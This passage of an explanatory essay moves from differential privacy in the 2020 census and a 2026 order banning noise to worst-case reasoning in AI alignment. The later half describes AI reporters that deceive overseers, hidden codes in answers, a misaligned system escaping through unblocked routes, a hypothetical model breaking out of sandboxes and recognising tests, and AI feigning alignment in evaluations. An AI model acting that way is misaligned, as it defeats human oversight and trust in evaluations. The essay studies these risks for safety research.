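### How accurate the 2020 figures are

Before the final release, the Bureau ran TopDown on the 2010 census so that people could compare the results with figures they knew. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard used one of these trial versions, with ε = 12.2, to study redistricting. Their paper, *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), lists how much the noise changed the populations of congressional districts.

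| State | Congressional districts | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 7 | 405 | 483 |
| Louisiana | 6 | 471 | 314 |
| Mississippi | 4 | 210 | 156 |
| North Carolina | 13 | 601 | 680 |
| Delaware | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Delaware's only district is the whole state, whose population count stays exact. Alabama's districts had about 683,000 people each, so an error of 483 people is 0.07%. But courts expect congressional districts to be equal almost to the person, and Kenny and colleagues argued that the noise would probably violate "One Person, One Vote" as courts currently interpret it. They also found that voting precincts with residents of several races, or with a balance of Democrats and Republicans, tended to lose people in the noisy counts, while more uniform precincts gained them.

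The Bureau answered that its trial versions weren't final. Within weeks of the study first appearing, it raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61 and used the increase to improve the figures that mapmakers need. In areas of at least 500 people, it aimed to get the share of the largest racial or ethnic group right to within five percentage points at least 95% of the time.

Kenny and colleagues also complained that the noise didn't stop them from predicting people's race. They combined surnames with the racial mix of each neighbourhood, and the predictions were about as good with TopDown as without it. Privacy researchers including Dwork, Nissim and Smith replied that this isn't a breach of privacy, because the prediction works just as well for someone who left their census form blank. Differential privacy allows such guesses, just as it allows the insurer's guesses about smokers.

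Later studies were more favourable to TopDown. *Census TopDown* (2022) used reconstructed data from Texas and found that mapmakers could still balance district populations tolerably well, and that courts could still detect racially polarised voting. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) compared millions of computer-drawn maps for state legislatures. It found that an analyst who ignored the noise could reach wrong conclusions about whether a map was legal, but that small adjustments, such as aiming for district populations slightly more equal than the law requires, were enough to fix this.

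In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023), Kenny's own group compared TopDown with the swapping it replaced and found them about equally accurate. The raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, but TopDown's corrections removed most of the error. Both methods generally caused no more error than the census already has from other sources, though the error can be large relative to the population of a small place.

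Those other errors are large. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census missed about 3.5% of Florida's residents, roughly fifty times the relative error in that Alabama district. Ruggles, a critic of differential privacy, told The Center Square that the Bureau added so little noise that the 2020 data were "virtually unaffected". Cory McCartan, a statistician who worked on both of Kenny's studies, agrees that errors from the noise matter mostly for single blocks, and that using block-level racial data to draw districts can magnify them.

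So the large ε kept accuracy similar to that of 2010. The complaint that noise ruined the census is hard to reconcile with the complaint that ε was too high to guarantee much privacy, and the evidence better supports the second.

### Two lawsuits that never reached the merits

Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Bureau had released any redistricting data. It argued that altered block counts would keep it from drawing equal districts and from protecting minority voters as the Voting Rights Act requires. A three-judge court refused to block the release that June. The case ended in a dismissal that did not decide whether differential privacy was legal and left Alabama free to sue again.

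Two groups of young Republicans in Florida filed the second suit in Tampa in September 2025, represented by America First Legal, a law firm co-founded by the presidential adviser Stephen Miller. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman from the state, joined them. They wanted the court to declare the 2020 census unlawful, order a new version without differential privacy and ban the method in the 2030 census. They also objected to imputation, the Bureau's practice of estimating how many people live at an address where no one responded. They said the two methods together had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress.

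Differential privacy can't have taken a House seat from any state, because the Census Bureau added no noise to the state totals. Imputation could have in principle, but the disputed kind, for shared residences such as dormitories and nursing homes, added only 16,500 people to Florida's count. McCartan, working for the other side, calculated that removing everyone added this way nationwide wouldn't have changed any state's number of seats.

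In February 2026 the court dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline. They filed a new version that attacked only imputation and dropped the claim about differential privacy, so the case no longer concerned added noise. The court dismissed this version too, on July 7, by two votes to one and without leave to refile. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In October, lawyers for the Trump administration asked the justices to uphold the dismissal, arguing that the plaintiffs had sued too late and couldn't show that imputation had harmed them (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*). A group of retirees and students also asked the justices to uphold it, with funding from the National Redistricting Foundation, an arm of the Democratic Party's redistricting effort (Pedroso, 2026, *NRF-Supported Voters Call on SCOTUS to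 Reject Conservative Legal Effort*). The Supreme Court seems not to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The order of June 4, 2026

By then the opponents of differential privacy had won by other means. On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26, published as the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures US economic output. The order ranks three ways of protecting published statistics.

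- Coarsening means giving less detail, for instance by rounding, grouping or publishing ranges. The order prefers it for every product.
- Suppression means leaving numbers out. The agencies may use it as a last resort, if the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would make the figures useless.
- Noise infusion means changing data by adding random values. The order forbids it for every product.

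Swapping doesn't obviously add random values, but the Bureau reads the ban as covering both swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). Under that reading, the order rules out the methods used in both 2010 and 2020. It also rules out every form of differential privacy, because differential privacy requires randomness and the remaining methods, rounding and suppression, involve no random draws.

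The order does not repeal Title 13, and under one of its clauses the policy is not to be read as conflicting with any law. The Bureau therefore has the same duty of confidentiality as before but fewer ways to carry it out. The order regulates what the Bureau does to the numbers without setting a limit on how much an attacker may learn from them. Differential privacy sets such a limit and leaves the method open.

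George Cook, who leads the Bureau, gave its reasons in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*. He wrote that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and that the order makes accuracy the top priority. He acknowledged that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail available for small areas and small groups. According to Brookings' *What’s the noise?*, supporters also find these methods more transparent and easier to understand. This is a fair point, because anyone can see that a table gives ages in ten-year bands, but few readers know how to interpret a town's population count that has been deliberately changed by a small amount.

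Some supporters have more political reasons. In August 2025 the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. It also argued that counting noncitizens takes political power away from conservative areas. In April 2026 Benjamin Osborne, a legal fellow there, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". An analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that noise tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones, as the example of the town and its hamlets suggests. Other allies of the lawsuit claimed that the noise favoured cities over the countryside.

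The complaint about citizenship is an odd argument for the order, because Title 13 requires the Census Bureau to prevent readers from working out an individual's answer. Abowd believes the think tank wants to know which blocks noncitizens live in. The order doesn't mention citizenship, and neither the Commerce Department nor the think tank answered Talking Points Memo's questions about motives.

### Four beer companies in a small county

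Cynthia Dwork and other researchers published a protest on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog in July. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) argues that the order limits the Bureau to techniques from the early 1970s, which work for national totals but fail for detailed local figures. Her main example builds on the economist Nathan Goldschlag's example about County Business Patterns, the Bureau's statistics on local employers.

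Goldschlag starts with a county that has one brewery. If the Bureau publishes the number of brewery workers there, it illegally reveals that company's size. If there are two breweries, each owner can subtract their own workers from the total and learn the other's size. The Bureau can avoid both problems by publishing nothing, but then someone thinking of opening a brewery learns nothing about the market.

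Dwork and her co-signers also describe a county where coarsening fails to protect anyone. Its two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each have a brewery and a bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. To avoid exposing any one business, the Bureau publishes only totals for two businesses at a time. With invented numbers, the figures might look like this.

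| Published total | Businesses it covers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| A. Beer businesses in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 52 |
| B. Beer businesses in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 43 |
| C. Brewing in the county | Both breweries | 65 |
| D. Bottling in the county | Both bottlers | 30 |
| E. Publicly owned beer businesses in the county | North Bend brewery and South Bend bottler | 58 |

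Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice and the South Bend brewery and bottler once each. Subtracting B removes the two South Bend businesses and leaves 65 + 58 − 43 = 80, which is twice the North Bend brewery's workforce, so the brewery has 40 workers. The North Bend bottler must then have 12, the South Bend brewery 25 and the South Bend bottler 18. Together, the totals reveal the size of all four companies, although each total looked safe by itself.

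The Bureau could guard against this by rounding, which the order also counts as coarsening. If it rounded each total to the nearest ten, the same sum would show only that the North Bend brewery has between about 38 and 52 workers. But rounding has no composition rule for calculating how much each further table reveals. A real agency publishes thousands of overlapping totals, and as in the earlier hospital example, someone can still work out the true values by combining answers that are all slightly wrong.

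Rounding isn't necessarily more accurate than noise, either. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by 2.5 on average. For a single table of people, Laplace noise with ε = 0.5 changes each count by 2 on average and has a proven privacy guarantee. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU), in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), makes the same general objection, that the order puts accuracy first but bans methods that are often more accurate than those it allows.

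The Bureau had reached a similar view before the order. A working group compared ten methods for protecting block populations in the 2030 census, including suppression, two kinds of rounding, three kinds of swapping and synthetic data. It judged each method by seven principles, such as transparency and control over accuracy, and chose noise with a formal privacy guarantee. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* still describes this decision but is marked as out of date.

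Many people who disliked the 2020 system also oppose the ban. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University, vice president of APDU, says even critics of the old methods worry about a decision made without public comment or expert review. Five associations of data users and researchers condemned the order on June 17, according to 404 Media's *The Trump Administration’s New Census Data Rules Are a Policy Disaster*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked what technical evidence supports the order.

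Dwork and her co-signers say that the ban will make the statistics less useful, weaken privacy protection, or both. They are right if the Bureau was already close to the best trade-off it could get between usefulness and protection, as its comparison of ten methods suggests. The size of the loss will vary by data product.

### What had changed by December 2026

The order applies only to new publications, so the 2020 census figures stay as they are. Researchers who use confidential data in the Bureau's secure centres may keep using noise in work they publish under their own names.

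The ban's first major disruption was to the American Community Survey (ACS), the Bureau's yearly survey of topics such as incomes, housing and commuting. The ACS had never used differential privacy, but it relied partly on swapping. On August 4 the Bureau postponed the 2025 results indefinitely, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of organisations that use census data, blamed the order in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. The results came out on October 29 instead of in September as usual. Census State Data Centers (2026) noted that day that they were the first ACS figures under the new policy.

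This release covers places with at least 65,000 people, and a shorter supplement covers those with at least 20,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2026). Those thresholds are unchanged from earlier years. The release was relatively easy to protect because a single household is hard to find among 65,000 people, with or without noise. The privacy risk is greater for the five-year figures, which go down to neighbourhoods and small towns. APDU expected the order to start affecting those figures this year too, and the Bureau plans to finish converting the whole survey by 2029.

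Business data face larger cuts. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators give hiring and wages by industry and county, and the Bureau has protected them with noise since 2002. Lars Vilhuber, an economist who helped create them, told Talking Points Memo that his team once simulated using suppression instead, and about 10% of the figures would have remained. The indicators will continue for now, along with other products built from states' unemployment insurance records, because the Bureau's agreements with the states require noise. The Bureau will apply the order when it updates those agreements. It is still looking for a way to protect County Business Patterns, and its Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression. Most of its main economic indicators already used suppression and won't change.

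At a statistics conference in August, Bureau officials conceded that the order will make some data impossible to publish (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*). APDU points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people, so coarsening the data could merge whole counties. Schools that plan by single year of age might get only five- or ten-year age groups.

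The ban will be hardest to apply to the 2030 census. The Bureau could publish exact populations for every block, as it did in 2010, and give race and age only for larger areas. But states use block-level data on race to comply with the Voting Rights Act, and those tables made the 2010 records easy to rebuild. The Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 to show what it can offer without noise.

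The questions on the form may also change. Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, reports that the White House budget office is reviewing proposals to add a citizenship question, treat noncitizens as nonresidents and undo recent standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity, and that public comments were due October 13. If the 2030 census asks about citizenship, the Bureau will have to protect the answer of the only noncitizen on a block by merging that block with others or leaving the number out.

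## Worst-case reasoning in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers want worst-case assurances about a system's behavior, like those differential privacy gives about what a computation leaks. Developers usually check alignment by running a model through many test situations and counting how often it misbehaves, which is an average-case measure. These researchers worry that a capable system with an unintended goal may search for situations the tests missed, or behave well only during testing.

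### Inputs that random tests never find

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) borrowed his version of this argument from computer security. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, he considers a program that reads one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Only 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Someone who tries a billion random inputs per second won't find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. Any process that selects for unusual results, malicious or not, can push a system into states that random tests never reach.

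Yudkowsky recommends removing assumptions instead of defending them. A programmer who worries about stolen passwords might encrypt the password file and hide the key. But the system can still recover every password, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the system can check passwords against but can't unscramble. The programmer then doesn't have to assume that nobody will read the file. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss differential privacy, but its local model similarly removes the need to trust whoever collects the data.

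Yudkowsky applies the same rule to AI. A developer might let an AI system improve itself overnight because dangerously fast improvement seems unlikely. He would make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that safety doesn't depend on a guess about how fast it will improve.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued that good average performance on the training data isn't enough if a powerful system can quickly do irreversible damage. He was more concerned about malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm, than about ordinary mistakes. Developers can train a second program to search for inputs that cause malign failures, but it will probably miss some. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, as Christiano imagines, a day of searching finds 16 failures and a year finds only 24, while a system in wide use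 may encounter far more situations than the search covered.

### Any plausible story of failure

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and described how he works in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what much larger neural networks will learn. He wants a training algorithm that works whatever those facts turn out to be.

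1. Propose an algorithm.
2. Look for any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system, or in which it costs too much to compete with ordinary training.
3. Add detail to the story, to check that it doesn't contradict itself or anything people know about the world.
4. If the story holds up, revise or replace the algorithm and start again.

One good story is enough to reject an algorithm, even if the events in it are unlikely. But the third step eliminates some stories. In one of Christiano's, an AI system predicts the world by simulating it in full physical detail. He realised that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. The problem came back when he changed the story so that the system used a simpler but still unfamiliar model of the world.

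This standard is demanding, but Christiano thinks it may make the research easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail takes much less time than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can also work with very simple examples, because the algorithm has to succeed on those too. At best, he expects convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, followed by a great deal of practical work. He doesn't expect a proof of safety, which some other researchers have proposed as the goal.

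### A diamond, a camera and two rounds of the game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the method as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases where they fail. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

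Some of those actions will keep the diamond safe. Others might replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. People watching the video can't tell the difference. But a predictor that correctly predicts the result of tampering must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The builder's task is to train an additional part, the reporter, that uses this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

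In the first round, the builder trains the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly in harder ones. The breaker describes two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into answers people understand. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

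| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters get everything right, so both fit the data equally well. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the honest reporter, because it makes the same mistake.

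To make the case concrete, the breaker assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's may have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator would search all the points for the diamond. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues reply that such a predictor is logically and physically possible, so a strategy has to work for it however unlikely it is.

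In the second round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and training penalises it.

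The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets every training example right. But it would still miss an attack that relies on some fact about transistors no human understands, and a system much more capable than people might find such an attack.

In later rounds, AI assistants help the humans extend their understanding. The breaker responds that a network might learn useful facts much more efficiently than people could learn to understand them, even with help. To win a round, the breaker has to describe a case where the model understands a simple question and has the information to answer it, but gives a plainly wrong answer.

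### 197 proposals and no solution

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to take the builder's role and propose solutions, for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A proposal could win without solving the whole problem if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the known counterexamples and warns that the rules "aren't fully precise".

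The contest drew 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, and the judges had a counterexample for each main family of winning proposals.

One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might hide the theft by raising a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. The screen goes up faster in each attempt, until on the tenth it rises between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely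 changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers abruptly.

Another popular idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI system, because honest answers should be useful. But a reporter could instead help the second system by hiding a code in its choice of words. If the builder prevents that, the reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

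The Center said it had to make "many fuzzy judgment calls" and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Privacy researchers had an easier job when they refuted the ε claimed for Backpropagation Clipping, because that ε implied a limit on how often their attack could succeed. There is no such limit for judging whether a story about a future AI system is plausible.

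### An "incredibly imprecise" problem

Christiano acknowledges this weakness in *My research methodology*, where he calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise" because it doesn't define a plausible story or list the facts about the world that an algorithm may rely on. He still thinks the problem is suitable for theoretical work, because people often solve theoretical problems, or learn why they can't, for reasons that don't depend on full precision. He also believes that a precise problem underlies the vague one and that researchers are gradually finding it.

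His main precedent is cryptography. Early cryptographers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. He adds that researchers can make most failure stories precise in the respects that matter, much as mathematicians can fill in the routine steps that a proof leaves out.

The history of differential privacy partly supports Christiano, though he doesn't make the comparison himself. Nearly thirty years passed between Dalenius's unattainable goal and the 2006 definition. But the cases that advanced the field were exact, such as Dinur and Nissim's proof about reconstructing a database from noisy answers. Christiano concedes that his work differs from ordinary computer science in a similar way. A theorist can specify every node and edge of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, but a story about the world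 always leaves something out.

In 2021 he put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He admitted that much of this estimate rested on intuition. The problem had seemed far harder to him ten years earlier, and modern machine learning is largely based on simple algorithms that look good on paper and also work at scale. He also thought egregious misalignment was such a strange kind of failure that people should be able to avoid it.

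A commenter objected to that last point, seeing this failure as the normal result of optimising for almost any goal because nobody can yet describe, even in outline, a training method that avoids it. Christiano compared the failure to a computer that starts recording its owner's keystrokes after opening a malicious file. That can easily happen without precautions, but it is so different from what anyone wanted that good code should rule it out. The analogy makes a solution seem possible in principle, but it gives little support for a number as high as 50%, since programmers know how to write a safer file reader and nobody knows how to train an honest reporter.

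### When to assume the worst

People assume the worst about AI for several reasons. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people often confuse these reasons, as he had recently done himself.

Sometimes a system really is working against its developers. If ten people check the proposed actions of a misaligned AI system for hidden dangers, the system will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss. This is true even though only a tiny share of possible actions are harmful, because the system isn't choosing at random.

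Shlegeris thinks training is different because stochastic gradient descent may produce a misaligned model but doesn't optimize for misalignment. If half of the models it might find were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk in training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, not just on whether any exist.

A partial defence helps less against a hostile system than against accidental failures in training. If a hostile system could escape in 100 ways and its developers block 99 of them, it can still use the last one, so they have gained little. But if training could go wrong in 100 equally likely ways and the developers prevent 99, the risk falls to about a hundredth of what it was.

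Differential privacy makes the same division, although Shlegeris doesn't draw the parallel. Nobody picks a mechanism's random draws in order to expose someone, so the definition allows a small probability of bad luck. But its guarantee must hold for every attacker and dataset, because an attacker may be trying to expose someone and may even have tampered with the data.

The human simulator in the vault example comes from a training process that isn't hostile. The breaker shows that training could produce the simulator but doesn't show that this is likely. A developer who had to choose a method tomorrow would want to know the odds. Christiano and his co-authors reject the method anyway because they want one that works regardless of the odds.

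Shlegeris recognises this as a separate reason for worst-case thinking, and compares it to cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this was usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Privacy researchers similarly assume that an attacker knows every record except one.

People may also focus on bad scenarios because their work could make the most difference there. Shlegeris suggests that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Under that model, a project that would raise a 50% chance of success to 52.5% would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.1%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it is very likely should work on better ones.

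Unlikely dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels training data, but he can imagine about 100 equally far-fetched dangers. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. He also mentions that people tend to plan too optimistically.

The reply to someone who calls a scenario far-fetched depends on which of these reasons applies. If a hostile system chooses the scenario, it may choose one because people consider it far-fetched. If the danger comes from a training process with no adversary behind it, the objection is serious, and both sides need evidence about how often training produces the kind of model in the scenario. A researcher who only wants a general solution can agree that the scenario is unlikely and continue the work.

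### Estimating disasters too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to turn parts of this programme into mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) is about making rough mathematical arguments precise. Mathematicians often assume, for example, that two events are independent until they find a reason to think otherwise. The Center presented this work as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Filan (2023), who interviewed Mark Xu about the work, explains that the researchers hoped to define a mechanistic anomaly, or something strange happening inside a network. In the vault example, the system might raise an alarm if the predictor predicted a visible diamond for an unusual reason, such as a tampered camera.

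That definition still doesn't exist. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. The Center has made more progress on the narrower question of how to estimate the probability of a rare disaster without waiting for one to happen. The Center's wider aim, according to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is to combine formal verification, which proves properties of software, with the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

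The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of what such an understanding could achieve. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and estimating it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

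The Center's matching sampling principle generalises this. It is the conjecture that every network design has an estimation method, and every setting of the network's parameters has a short explanation of how the network works, which the method can use to estimate the network's average output. For any N, the method must be at least as accurate as running the network on N random inputs and take no longer. In the first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so the Center requires the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

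The method must also be mechanistic, which the Center hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it means the method must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and its structure suggests an average output of 0. If the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method counts only those 100 inputs and estimates about 0.0001, unless it has an explanation for why the others should be similar. The rule is meant to prevent people from trusting a model merely because it behaves well on the inputs they happen to try, even though the resulting estimate can look bad, as it does here.

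In May 2026 the Center published a proof for one case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random, untrained parameters, whose inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. One example is a single artificial neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging its output over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an answer that is wrong by about 0.006, but one can calculate the true average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.4, directly from the formula for the bell curve.

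Exact calculation is usually impractical for a whole network, so Wu and colleagues track a summary of the signals from layer to layer. The summary starts with averages, variances and correlations, and can include terms for how far the signals depart from a bell curve. More terms make the estimate more accurate but slower to compute. In networks with n neurons per layer, the method is as accurate as sampling and, for high enough accuracy, about n times faster. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, a large enough n and neurons that compute polynomials.

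The researchers also tested networks with 256 neurons per layer and the more common type of neuron described above. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, they were 10 to 100 times more accurate, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. For rare events, a method that used about as much computation as sampling 5,695 random inputs could estimate probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling would usually have found no examples.

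This is an average-case theorem, although it came out of a worst-case programme. The estimates are accurate on average over random networks, but trained networks aren't random. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems. They expect a solution to need access to the training process.

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond how it responds to inputs. If a finished network's workings could be hidden this way, inspecting it would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms. According to its overview, the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and it has recently spent little time on defining what an aligned system should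 do.

Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI can do the researchers' work for them. The plan depends on whether every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, which he thinks very likely, and on whether finding that explanation is about as hard as training the network, which he thinks less likely than not. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. He sees the Center's work as a backup plan for that case.

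### What a measured failure rate leaves open

Without such estimates, developers have to rely on measured rates. Suppose a developer runs a new model through 1,000 scenarios in a sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. The model breaks out in 2% of them, compared with 20% for the developer's previous model.

The fall would be useful evidence that the new model behaves better in these scenarios. But 2% is an average over situations the developer chose, and it doesn't show what would happen if the model, or someone using it, searched for situations where the safeguards fail. A privacy audit has a similar limitation, but its result can be compared with the upper limit on ε from the proof for DP-SGD. The developer in this example has no proven upper limit on how often the model would leave a sandbox.

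A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test, and Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware of being evaluated. Suppose that in 950 of the 1,000 scenarios, the model in the example mentions that it might be in a test. This wouldn't show that the suspicion improved its behavior, but it would leave only 50 scenarios for checking how the model behaves without that suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 50, its true failure rate in such cases could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

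More scenarios of the same kind would reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they wouldn't help if the model recognised the remaining tests without mentioning it. Christiano also warns that an AI system whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, so further training might make it more capable without correcting its goals.

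## Guarantees of the same kind for robustness, copyright and AI safety

Developers can't prove a limit on how often a model will break out of its sandbox, but researchers have written worst-case definitions for some other properties of AI systems. The best developed definition is for image classifiers. An attacker can make a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign by slightly changing the picture's pixels, choosing the changes that most confuse the network. Many early defences seemed to work until somebody tried a better attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 defences that were weaker than first reported.

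### Certifying a picture with noise

A certified defence comes with a proof. Write a picture as a list of numbers x, and let α be the attacker's change to those numbers. A classifier f is robust at x, up to size L, if

f(x + α) = f(x) for every α with ‖α‖ ≤ L.

Here ‖α‖ is the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. The 2-norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The pictures within distance L of x form a ball around it, which gives the norm-ball definition its name. The attacker may know everything about the network and have unlimited computing power, but can only use pictures inside the ball.

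Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that differential privacy already limits the effect of small changes. They treat the picture as the dataset and its pixels as the records, so two pictures are neighbours if they differ by at most L. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the picture or to an early layer of the network. Everything after that is post-processing, so the score the network gives each label is differentially private. An attacker can therefore change a label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. (This protects the classifier's answer, not the people in its training data.)

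Suppose δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, so the factor is 1.65. If "stop sign" has an average score of 0.75 and the next label has 0.20, an attacker can push the first no lower than 0.45 and the second no higher than 0.33, so the label can't change. With scores of 0.60 and 0.30, the limits are 0.36 and 0.49, so the method can't certify the picture. In general, when δ = 0, the method can certify a picture only if the top score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up. An attack twice as large doubles ε, by the rule for group privacy.

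Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a large network, so PixelDP estimates them by running the network on the same picture many times, often a few hundred, with fresh noise each time. It allows for sampling error in the estimates.

Lecuyer and colleagues tested this on Inception, a large network that labelled 77.5% of ImageNet test pictures correctly without the defence. The noise lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. The certified accuracy was 60%, meaning the network labelled 60% of the test pictures correctly and provably would still have done so after any change with a 2-norm of up to 0.1, where each number in the picture runs from 0 to 1. Later versions of the idea, known as randomised smoothing, certify larger changes.

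Still, 0.1 is a tiny change. Spread evenly over the 268,000 numbers in one of these pictures, it alters each by about 0.0002, a twentieth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The certificate also guarantees the worst case for only one picture, while the 60% is an average over a test set. Lecuyer and colleagues accept this limit because nobody has a good definition of the pictures a classifier might plausibly be given. A developer can partly work around it by checking each picture for a certificate and sending those without one to a person.

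### Knocking over the stop sign

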